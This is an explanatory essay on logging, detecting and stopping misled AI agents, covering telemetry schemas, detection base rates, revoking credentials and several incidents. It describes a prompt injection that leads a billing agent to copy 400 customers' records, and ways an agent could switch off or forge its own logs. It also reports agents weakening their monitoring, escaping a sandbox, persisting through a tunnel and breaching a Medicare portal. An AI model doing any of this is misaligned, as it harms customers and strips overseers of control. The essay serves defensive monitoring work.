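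The field names change between releases. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One change replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name would miss records from updated software. The name for the number of tokens written to a cache has also changed, and Elastic's Cowork integration still lists the older one.

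Vendors also depart from the conventions. Claude Code uses its own names for token counts and excludes cached tokens from the input total, while the conventions include them. Its events can also change between versions. Current versions no longer send `safety_event`, which recorded the outcomes of various safety checks, so a search that depends on it will find nothing from them.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security records such as logins and process starts. Version 1.8.0 came out on 16 March 2026 with fields for AI operations, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, a post by the AWS director who led OCSF's founding. The new fields form a profile, a set of fields that attaches to existing types of record. A copy of the schema published by lmodel shows them attached to records of API calls, data access and processes. Security teams could therefore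 keep their existing SIEM searches for API calls and use the AI fields as extra detail. One field gives the AI's role in a message, with values that include "tool", "agent" and "orchestrator".

TinyFish points out that OpenTelemetry's agent fields identify the software that ran, but not who allowed it to act or under what limits. A specification hosted by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, shows how to write an agent's tool call as an OCSF record. Its example puts the agent in the user field. This works when the billing agent runs alone at night, but when it acts for Maria, the record also needs a field for her.

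The OCSF and OpenTelemetry maintainers have begun working together, so the two schemes may become easier to combine. Until the field names stop changing, a company would benefit from keeping each vendor's original record beside the translated one, as Elastic does in its sample Cowork event. The company can then retranslate old records when a name changes.

### Missing, late and out-of-order records

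Some products record the conversation but not the agent's actions. A conversation log might contain the sentence "I have retried the charge" even if the retry failed or the agent never attempted it. Only the tool result or the payment service's own log can show what happened. Records of tool calls can also be incomplete. When a user mentions a file with an @ sign in Claude Code, the mention produces no tool call. Claude Code logs an event for many of these mentions, but the event doesn't include the file's name.

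Exporters usually hold events in memory and send them in batches. If events arrive faster than the exporter can send them, its queue fills up and it drops some. The exporter is therefore more likely to lose records when an agent runs many commands in a short time, which may be the period an investigator cares about. A crash can also destroy unsent events.

Other failures stop the records completely. If a company uses a script to supply the login details for its collector and the script fails, Claude Code's exports fail until the script works again. Niemi warns that Cowork's export fails silently when its sandbox can't reach the gateway. Anthropic has since fixed one cause by automatically adding the collector to the sandbox's list of permitted addresses, but the employee's computer must still be able to reach the collector.

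An empty log looks the same whether the agent was idle or the exporter was broken, so the company needs an independent count of sessions. If the EDR sensors detected 200 Claude Code sessions in a day and the SIEM received events from only 180, someone should investigate the other 20. For the billing agent, the company could compare the number of database accounts Vault created with the number of sessions the agent reported.

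Logging delays matter more for stopping an attack than for investigating one. *Claude Code*, a guide from the monitoring vendor Last9, gives five seconds as the default interval between batches of log events. In Elastic's sample Cowork event, the prompt reached Elasticsearch about nine seconds after the user sent it. An agent can run many commands in that time, so it could finish copying a customer table before the SIEM received the first record of it.

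Clocks cause a different problem, because each record contains the time on the machine that wrote it. Suppose the billing agent's machine is three seconds fast:

1. At 02:14:07, the agent queries the database. Its machine records the tool call at 02:14:10.
2. The database, whose clock is right, records the query at 02:14:07.
3. In the SIEM, the query appears three seconds before the tool call that caused it. An investigator could easily attribute it to the agent's previous step.

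A company can synchronise its clocks and record both when each event happened and when its record arrived. A record that seems to have arrived before its event shows that the clocks disagree. A shared trace ID is better still, because the investigator can match the tool call to the query without comparing times.

Sequence numbers alone can't reliably order the events in a session. Niemi describes the number as always increasing, but Anthropic explains that it starts again from zero whenever the program restarts, even if the session continues. Anthropic recommends sorting by time and using the sequence number only for events with the same time.

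### Keeping the log outside the agent's authority

Ordinary code in the agent program logs Claude Code's events, so a misled model can't simply leave a tool call out of the log. But commands the model runs may be able to change what the program exports, just as they may be able to remove a hook.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a settings file inside a code repository can turn off event export by setting the exporter to `none`, unless someone has locked this option at a higher level, such as in the managed settings. Coding agents routinely edit repository files, and if an agent could change this one, later sessions in that repository might leave no events. Locking the collector's address doesn't prevent this, because the option that turns export on or off follows separate rules, so an administrator has to lock both.

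An agent may also be able to forge records. Niemi's published gateway configuration accepts a single token, and the sample settings file for employees' computers contains a token in plain text. If every computer has the same token, an agent that reads the file could send false events in any employee's name. A separate token for each computer would at least show which computer the false events came from.

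In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. Companies should therefore keep record collection outside the agent's control. The account an agent runs under shouldn't be able to edit the export settings, reconfigure the collector or delete anything from the SIEM.

The company also needs a record of every important action in at least one system the agent doesn't control. If the billing agent switched off its own telemetry, Vault would still log its request for a database account, the database would log its query, and the ticket system would store its reply. If the agent had administrative rights over the database, it could turn off the database log too, which is another reason to keep its permissions narrow.

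### How much text to keep

Full prompts and tool outputs are the best evidence of a prompt injection because they contain the injected text. However, they are expensive to store, and leaking them would be dangerous.

Claude Code can export the complete request each time it calls the model. Each request repeats the conversation so far, so the exports take up much more space than the conversation. Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls, one per request, and each adds 5 KB to the conversation. The conversation ends with 200 KB of tool calls and results. The 41 requests, including a last one for the final answer, together contain 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 4,100 KB, about twenty times as much. The log also has many copies of any customer record that the agent read early on, and the company may have to find every copy if the customer asks it to delete the data.

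By default, Claude Code truncates each exported request at 60 KB, a limit this example reaches after about twelve tool calls. From then on, the log would probably repeat the start of the conversation and omit the newest messages. Claude Code can write the complete requests to files instead, but they stay on the agent's machine until another program collects them, and a misled agent might read or alter them there.

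The exported text can include any password that the agent found or printed. Anyone who can search the SIEM can read that password, and the copy may outlast the local transcript. A collector can remove sensitive fields before they reach the SIEM, but it has to remove every field that holds a copy of the text. Claude Code puts the text of a prompt in both `prompt` and `prompt_text`, so a rule that removes only `prompt` leaves the whole text in the log. The second field exists because some databases confuse `prompt` with another field, `prompt.id`.

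Employees also have an interest in what is recorded, because prompts show how they work and what they struggle with. Whatever the content setting, the metadata in Cowork's events includes the employee's email address (on ordinary Anthropic accounts) and the paths of the folders the employee connected. A folder name such as "Redundancies 2027" reveals a good deal by itself. Anthropic also warns that an API error message can repeat part of the request that caused it, even with content capture off.

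For the billing agent, a reasonable compromise would be to keep the fields in the sample record for every action and store the full text separately, where few people can read it and it is deleted after a short time. Investigators would open that store only for a specific incident. But if nobody notices an injection before the text is deleted, the company will know what the agent did but probably not what led it to do so.

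### Legal limits on retention

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 26 places the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify which fields the logs must contain, so it doesn't expressly require a record of every tool call.

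Whether these duties apply depends mainly on what a company uses the agent for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, so an agent that scores CVs would probably qualify. Repairing failed charges isn't on the list. Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days by default, which would be much too early if they were the only logs of a high-risk system.

The Act, adopted by the EU in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Companies should check the date in the current consolidated text of the Act.

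The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. A company that stores metadata and full text separately can justify a different retention period for each, such as a year for the record of who did what and a few weeks for the conversations.

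## How an alert is raised and the agent is cut off

Six months of stored records help an investigator, but to stop an agent while it is copying customer data, the SIEM has to detect the harmful session and somebody then has to act on the alert.

### Joining records into an alert

With the correlation ID in Vault's log, a SIEM can trace a database query to the agent's session and find the ticket the agent read just before. A detection rule tests records like these and raises an alert when they meet its condition. Most rules work in one of three ways:

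- A fixed rule tests one record against a set condition, such as "a query by the billing agent returned more than 50 customers". It works from the first day, and an analyst can tell why it fired. But an agent that makes 400 queries for one customer each never triggers it.
- A sequence rule looks for several events that share a value and occur in a certain order within a set time. For example, a session reads one customer's ticket, queries another customer's payments, and then replies to the ticket. The rule fails if any of these records is missing, arrives too late or lacks the session identifier.
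- A behaviour baseline is a statistical description of what an account usually does. The software might learn that the billing agent looks up one or two customers per ticket, and raise an alert when it looks up 400. Nobody has to foresee the attack, but the alert shows only that the session was unusual.

### Why an agent's normal behaviour is hard to learn

An agent's work can change overnight because someone edits its prompt, connects a new tool or switches it to another model, whereas an employee's work usually changes over months. A new model may make five small queries where the old one made a single large one. The workload can change just as fast. If a bank outage causes 600 charges to fail, the billing agent has a good reason to look up 600 customers, and an attack that adds 15 more lookups is hard to spot in the nightly total.

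The company could start a new baseline after every change, but it would have no useful baseline until enough sessions had run. It could also keep a separate baseline for each combination of task, model and prompt, but each would be built from fewer sessions. Baselines should work best for a narrow agent like the billing agent, and worst for a coding assistant whose tasks vary widely. If the assistant uses its developer's login, the baseline also mixes the developer's activity with the assistant's.

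Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, a service that looks for compromised accounts, builds baselines for agents. In May 2026 Microsoft listed six risk detections. Two compare an agent with its own past to find access to unfamiliar resources or a spike in sign-ins. The others cover failed attempts to reach forbidden resources, sign-ins on behalf of a user already considered risky, known attack patterns, and an administrator's own finding that the agent is compromised. All six were "offline", which in Entra means the service evaluates activity afterwards rather than during the sign-in. Neither baseline detection would raise an alert if the billing agent signed in as usual and then made 400 queries to its usual database.

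SIEM vendors offer baselines that use more kinds of records. Help Net Security's *Exabeam helps teams assess their security posture around AI usage* describes a January 2026 release that extends Exabeam's behaviour analytics to agents. In August, Securonix announced a product that looks for abnormal agent activity, risky tool calls and unusual prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Securonix enhances Unified Defense SIEM with AI agent detection*. Neither announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, nor does Microsoft's documentation for its six detections. Buyers therefore have to measure both by planting test incidents and counting the alerts that ordinary work sets off.

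### How many alerts are real

The false-alarm rate matters more than it might seem, because harmful sessions are rare. Let p be the share of sessions that are harmful, s the share of harmful sessions that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are real is then:

```
sp / (sp + f(1 - p))
```

Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A million sessions include 100 harmful ones, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts, or 0.9%, are real. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, finding one real incident takes almost 19 hours on average.

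The table shows what happens to this hypothetical detector when the company improves it.

| Detector | Real alerts per million sessions | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Two independent detectors like the one in the top row, both of which must fire | 81 | 100 | 45% |

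Requiring two detectors to agree helps a great deal, while perfect detection barely helps. This is the statistical case for joining records from several systems. But the last row assumes that the detectors make their mistakes independently. After a bank outage, a harmless session might trigger both detectors by making an unusual number of queries and sending an unusual number of replies. If the two detectors always made the same mistakes, combining them would remove no false alerts.

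Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews cases from the company's managed detection service, in which Sophos analysts investigate customers' alerts. Between 2 July 2025 and 29 June 2026, 86 cases were tagged for AI involvement. Sophos confirmed 34 as adversarial. Another 25 came from harmless AI developer tools that had triggered behavioural rules, and the remaining 27 only contained an AI keyword.

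So 40% of the tagged cases were real, far more than 0.9%. But these were cases rather than raw alerts, so many false alarms had probably been filtered out before anyone applied the tag. Nearly all of the 34 real cases also involved criminals who disguised malware as AI software, often as an installer for Claude. Sophos describes no confirmed case in which a customer's own agent followed injected instructions, although in two cases a malicious package ran and Sophos could not tell whether a person or an agent had installed it. We therefore can't judge from the review how well anyone detects a misled agent. We can get an idea of the extra work agents cause, because for every four real cases, the analysts handled about three that a developer's AI tool had triggered.

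### A tunnel on a developer's Mac

A case from July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a real incident from a harmless one, even when the alerts are linked. Analysts at Elastic were following two leads, and on 23 July they traced both to the same Mac. One was a web domain with a bad reputation, which a coding agent's processes had contacted. The other was a group of endpoint alerts, including one for an AI tool that had installed something to run permanently.

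Together, the alerts showed that a Claude Code session on that computer had used a tunnel service, which gives a program on a laptop a public web address, to put a local application on the internet. The application appeared to be an administration dashboard. The agent logged in to it through the public address, retrieved spending figures, and installed startup items that would keep the tunnel open after a restart. Some sessions from that period had permission prompts turned off.

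Separate rules had fired for the network destinations, a search for running processes and the startup items, but no single rule covered this sequence. Since 20 July, the Mac had also produced alerts that would have been easy to dismiss on their own, mostly for tunnel and VPN software and for programs the agent had started.

Several details pointed to an attack. The session sent a password through an anonymous tunnel and contacted the login page repeatedly until the page responded, much as malware checks in with its operator. Some of the session's status messages were in Russian. But developers also use these tunnel services to share their work, so Elastic gave little weight to the domain's bad reputation. The requests looked like someone testing their own dashboard, and the search for running processes seemed meant to check that related services were up rather than to find security software.

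Elastic did not rule out either explanation. Its analysts worked from process, file and network records, which don't contain the developer's request. Prompts, which Elastic collects from its own engineers' agents, might have shown which explanation was correct.

Elastic still treats such a case as high severity and advises analysts not to close an alert just because a trusted coding agent started the process. This seems right, because an administration page on the public internet is dangerous whoever put it there. An analyst can close the tunnel before asking the developer about it.

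### The billing agent is attacked

Suppose the company has connected all five systems to its billing agent, which runs at night in the company's cloud under its own agent identity. An attacker with a customer account submits a ticket about a failed charge. Further down in the ticket, the attacker tells the agent to collect other customers' payment details and send them to an outside web address, or to include them in its reply if that fails. The agent follows the instructions and queries the records of 400 customers, although it needs only one customer's records to fix the charge.

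| Step | What can record it | What can block it | If that connection is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obtains a token and a database account | Entra and Vault | Entra or Vault, if the agent is unapproved | The agent uses a fixed password, which other programs may share |
| The agent reads the ticket | The ticket system, and a hook in the agent's loop | The hook, if it recognises the injection | The instruction reaches the model unchecked |
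| The agent queries 400 customers | The database and the MCP server | Database permissions, or a limit in the MCP server | The company can't tell whose records the agent read |
| The agent contacts the outside address | EDR and the network gateway | A list of permitted addresses, or network DLP | The records leave the company |
| The agent puts the records in its reply | The ticket system and the agent's telemetry | A check on the tool call, or DLP in the agent program | The attacker reads them in the ticket |

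Entra and Vault can do little here, because the agent is approved and its access requests are the same as on any other night. The hook might catch the injected text. If it doesn't, the best protection is a database account that can read only the records of the customer who wrote the ticket, since the other 399 queries would then return nothing.

If the agent does get the records, the network gateway can still block the connection to the outside address. But the agent may then try another route, as Codex did when Sophos blocked its download. Here the ticket already suggests sending the records in a reply, and the agent has to be able to reply to tickets. DLP in the agent program would catch full card numbers in the reply but could miss a summary of the records.

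The refused connection makes a very good alert. The billing agent needs only a few addresses, so a fixed rule that fires whenever the agent tries any other address should produce few false alarms. With a sequence rule, the SIEM can add to the alert the 400 queries and the ticket that came before them. If the agent's telemetry is missing, the SIEM still has the refused connection and the queries, but an analyst would have to search that night's tickets for the cause. If the database log is missing, the company may have to treat every customer's payment data as exposed.

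A connected system may also fail to block an agent. Microsoft warns that Entra allows every token request from an agent if the company has no Conditional Access policy for agents. Entra ID Protection could then list the billing agent as risky while Entra kept issuing it tokens. Microsoft writes in its security guidance that a compromised agent could keep its access "indefinitely".

### Cutting the agent off

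Once an analyst decides that the alert is real, the company has to do several things, roughly in this order:

1. Stop the session. It is better to pause the agent's container than to delete it, because the container may hold the only copy of the conversation. Stopping the session doesn't remove anything the agent has set up to run by itself. The startup items on the developer's Mac, for instance, would have kept the tunnel open.
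2. Revoke tokens and leases. Vault can end the lease on the temporary database account. The payment service's API key has no lease, so someone has to replace it at the payment service.
3. Disable the agent identity, so that the agent can't get new tokens.
4. Isolate the machine. EDR products can usually cut a computer off from the network while keeping their own connection to it. Any other jobs on that machine will stop too.
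5. Save the evidence. This includes the agent's transcript and memory files, the logs from each system, and the ticket itself, which the attacker may be able to edit. Entra keeps its risk detections for up to 90 days, and a company can export them to its SIEM.

Entra offers several ways to carry out step 3. An administrator can mark the agent as compromised, which sets its risk to high, but this blocks the agent only if the company has a Conditional Access policy that acts on high risk. Disabling the agent works without such a policy. A Datadog Security Labs guide to compromised agents also covers deletion, but disabling is the better choice during an investigation because it keeps the directory entry and its details. If the attacker has the blueprint's credential, the administrator has to disable the whole blueprint.

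If a company doesn't know which agents are affected, it can block all of them with three Conditional Access policies, one for each way of obtaining a token. Microsoft recommends trying the policies in report-only mode first. There is little time for that during an incident, so it makes sense to prepare them in advance. Microsoft also warns that features relying on agent identities may fail without explanation and lead to many support requests.

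Microsoft says all of these measures stop new sign-ins and new tokens, but it doesn't promise that they cancel tokens the agent already has. A company should assume those tokens work until they expire unless its own tests show otherwise. Disabling the agent in Entra also doesn't affect its Vault lease or API key.

### How long the exposure lasts

The time during which a misled agent can do damage has three parts:

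```
exposure time = detection time + decision time
                + the shorter of (remaining credential life, revocation delay)
```

Suppose the SIEM raises an alert 10 minutes after the agent's first improper query, and an analyst takes 20 minutes to decide that the alert is real. The company then blocks the agent from renewing its credential and starts to revoke the current one, which takes another 10 minutes. In the worst case, the agent renewed its credential just before the decision.

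The last column of the table applies to a thief who can't renew the credential and copied it as soon as the agent received it.

| Credential | Misled agent, with revocation | Misled agent, without revocation | Stolen copy, without revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 minutes | 35 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 40 minutes | 90 minutes | 1 hour |
| Permanent | 40 minutes | No limit | No limit |

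Short-lived credentials are very effective against theft, and they limit how long access lasts when a company cannot revoke it. If an agent has been misled and the company can revoke its access, a five-minute credential shortens the exposure by only five minutes compared with a permanent one. Detection and decision take 30 of the 35 minutes, and at one query per second the agent could read 2,100 customer records in those 35 minutes. If the attack starts at 02:14 and nobody looks at the alert until 09:00, the exposure lasts almost seven hours even with five-minute credentials.

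The company could remove the decision time by letting the SIEM stop a session automatically. With the hypothetical detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, the SIEM would interrupt 111 harmless sessions for every harmful one. That may be acceptable for the billing agent, because a repair can usually wait until morning, but it would be much less acceptable for an agent that handles urgent payments.

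### Why disabling the user's account is often the wrong tool

The billing agent has its own identity, so an administrator can disable it without affecting anyone else. That is harder when an agent works through an employee's login. Suppose Maria asks an agent to look up a charge, and the agent follows an instruction hidden in a ticket to read hundreds of customer records. The identity system attributes this activity to Maria's account. The obvious response is to disable the account, but that would also lock Maria out.

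Maria then loses her email and everything else she works with, although she did nothing wrong and can best explain what she asked the agent to do. The agent may keep working, because disabling her account doesn't cancel an API key or database password it found in her files. Disabling the account is still the right response if somebody has stolen her password or a session cookie. It may also be the only quick option if the agent uses her open sessions and has no identity of its own.

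In October 2026, Microsoft announced controls that continuously estimate each agent's risk from identity, data, endpoint, cloud and network signals and from the agent's own activity, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026). As the risk rises, the controls can block the agent from writing, narrow the data it can reach, restrict its network connections, shorten or revoke its access, or require a person's approval. At the highest risk levels, they can isolate or stop the agent. Employees keep their own access. Microsoft says the risk estimate entered preview on 17 November.

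Graded restrictions reduce the harm from false alarms, so a company can act on weaker evidence. An agent that loses write access for an hour by mistake disrupts the business less than one that stops completely. But the restriction has to match the attack. In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expenses encounters suspicious instructions and loses permission to approve expenses but can still review them. That works when the attacker wants a payment approved. The billing agent's attacker wants to read records, and an agent with read access can keep collecting them. Blocking writes would help only if it also stopped the agent from replying to tickets.

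These controls require agents to have separate identities, which Microsoft is extending to agents that its sensors discover on employees' computers. The risk estimate has the same base-rate problem as any other detection method, and Help Net Security's report on the announcement includes no error rates.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

An agent can keep running for hours after monitoring has detected a problem, as happened at OpenAI. In September 2026 one of its research models reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to stop. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

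In November OpenAI introduced a system to make stopping faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central service that tracks the company's research jobs, including model training and evaluation, and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job receives an ID from Control Room.
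2. The job sends this ID with every request for model output.
3. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system has ordered the job to stop, Control Room refuses the request, and the job gets no further output.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that helps the system handle the number of requests, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests.

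A strength of this design is that it doesn't rely on the job to obey a stop order. A company could copy it by sending its agents' model requests through a gateway that can refuse a session's next request. The agent loop can't continue without the model, but a command that is already running can finish, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a stopped job's own process may also keep running without model output.

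The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they cover only the last part of the exposure time. A 35-second stop would have made little difference in September if staff had still spent two hours wondering whether to stop the run. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how often it uses the system or how many stops were false alarms. Control Room covers only OpenAI's research jobs, so customers cannot use it to stop their own agents.

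### The Medicare breach and the delay in notification

An agent can also damage systems that belong to somebody else, who then depends on its operator for a warning. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending in Australia. After it failed to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament, with dates in Australian time:

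| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the first access to 18 June, which explains the extra day in its title.

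OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took about four weeks to notify the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI emailed the notice to a public inbox for security tips. According to Tom's Hardware, staff checked the inbox once a day, and the minister responsible said it attracted hoaxes.

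OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's own systems had not detected the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why.

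The agent got in through a flaw in the portal's public interface, without a password or a private account, so revoking a credential would not have helped. OpenAI could stop its agent, but only Services Australia could repair the flaw, and it didn't know the flaw existed. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it during those 12 weeks. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and continued its investigation afterwards.

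The billing agent's owner would face the same question about its customers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives a company 72 hours after it becomes aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company can supply details later, so it doesn't have to finish reading the logs first.
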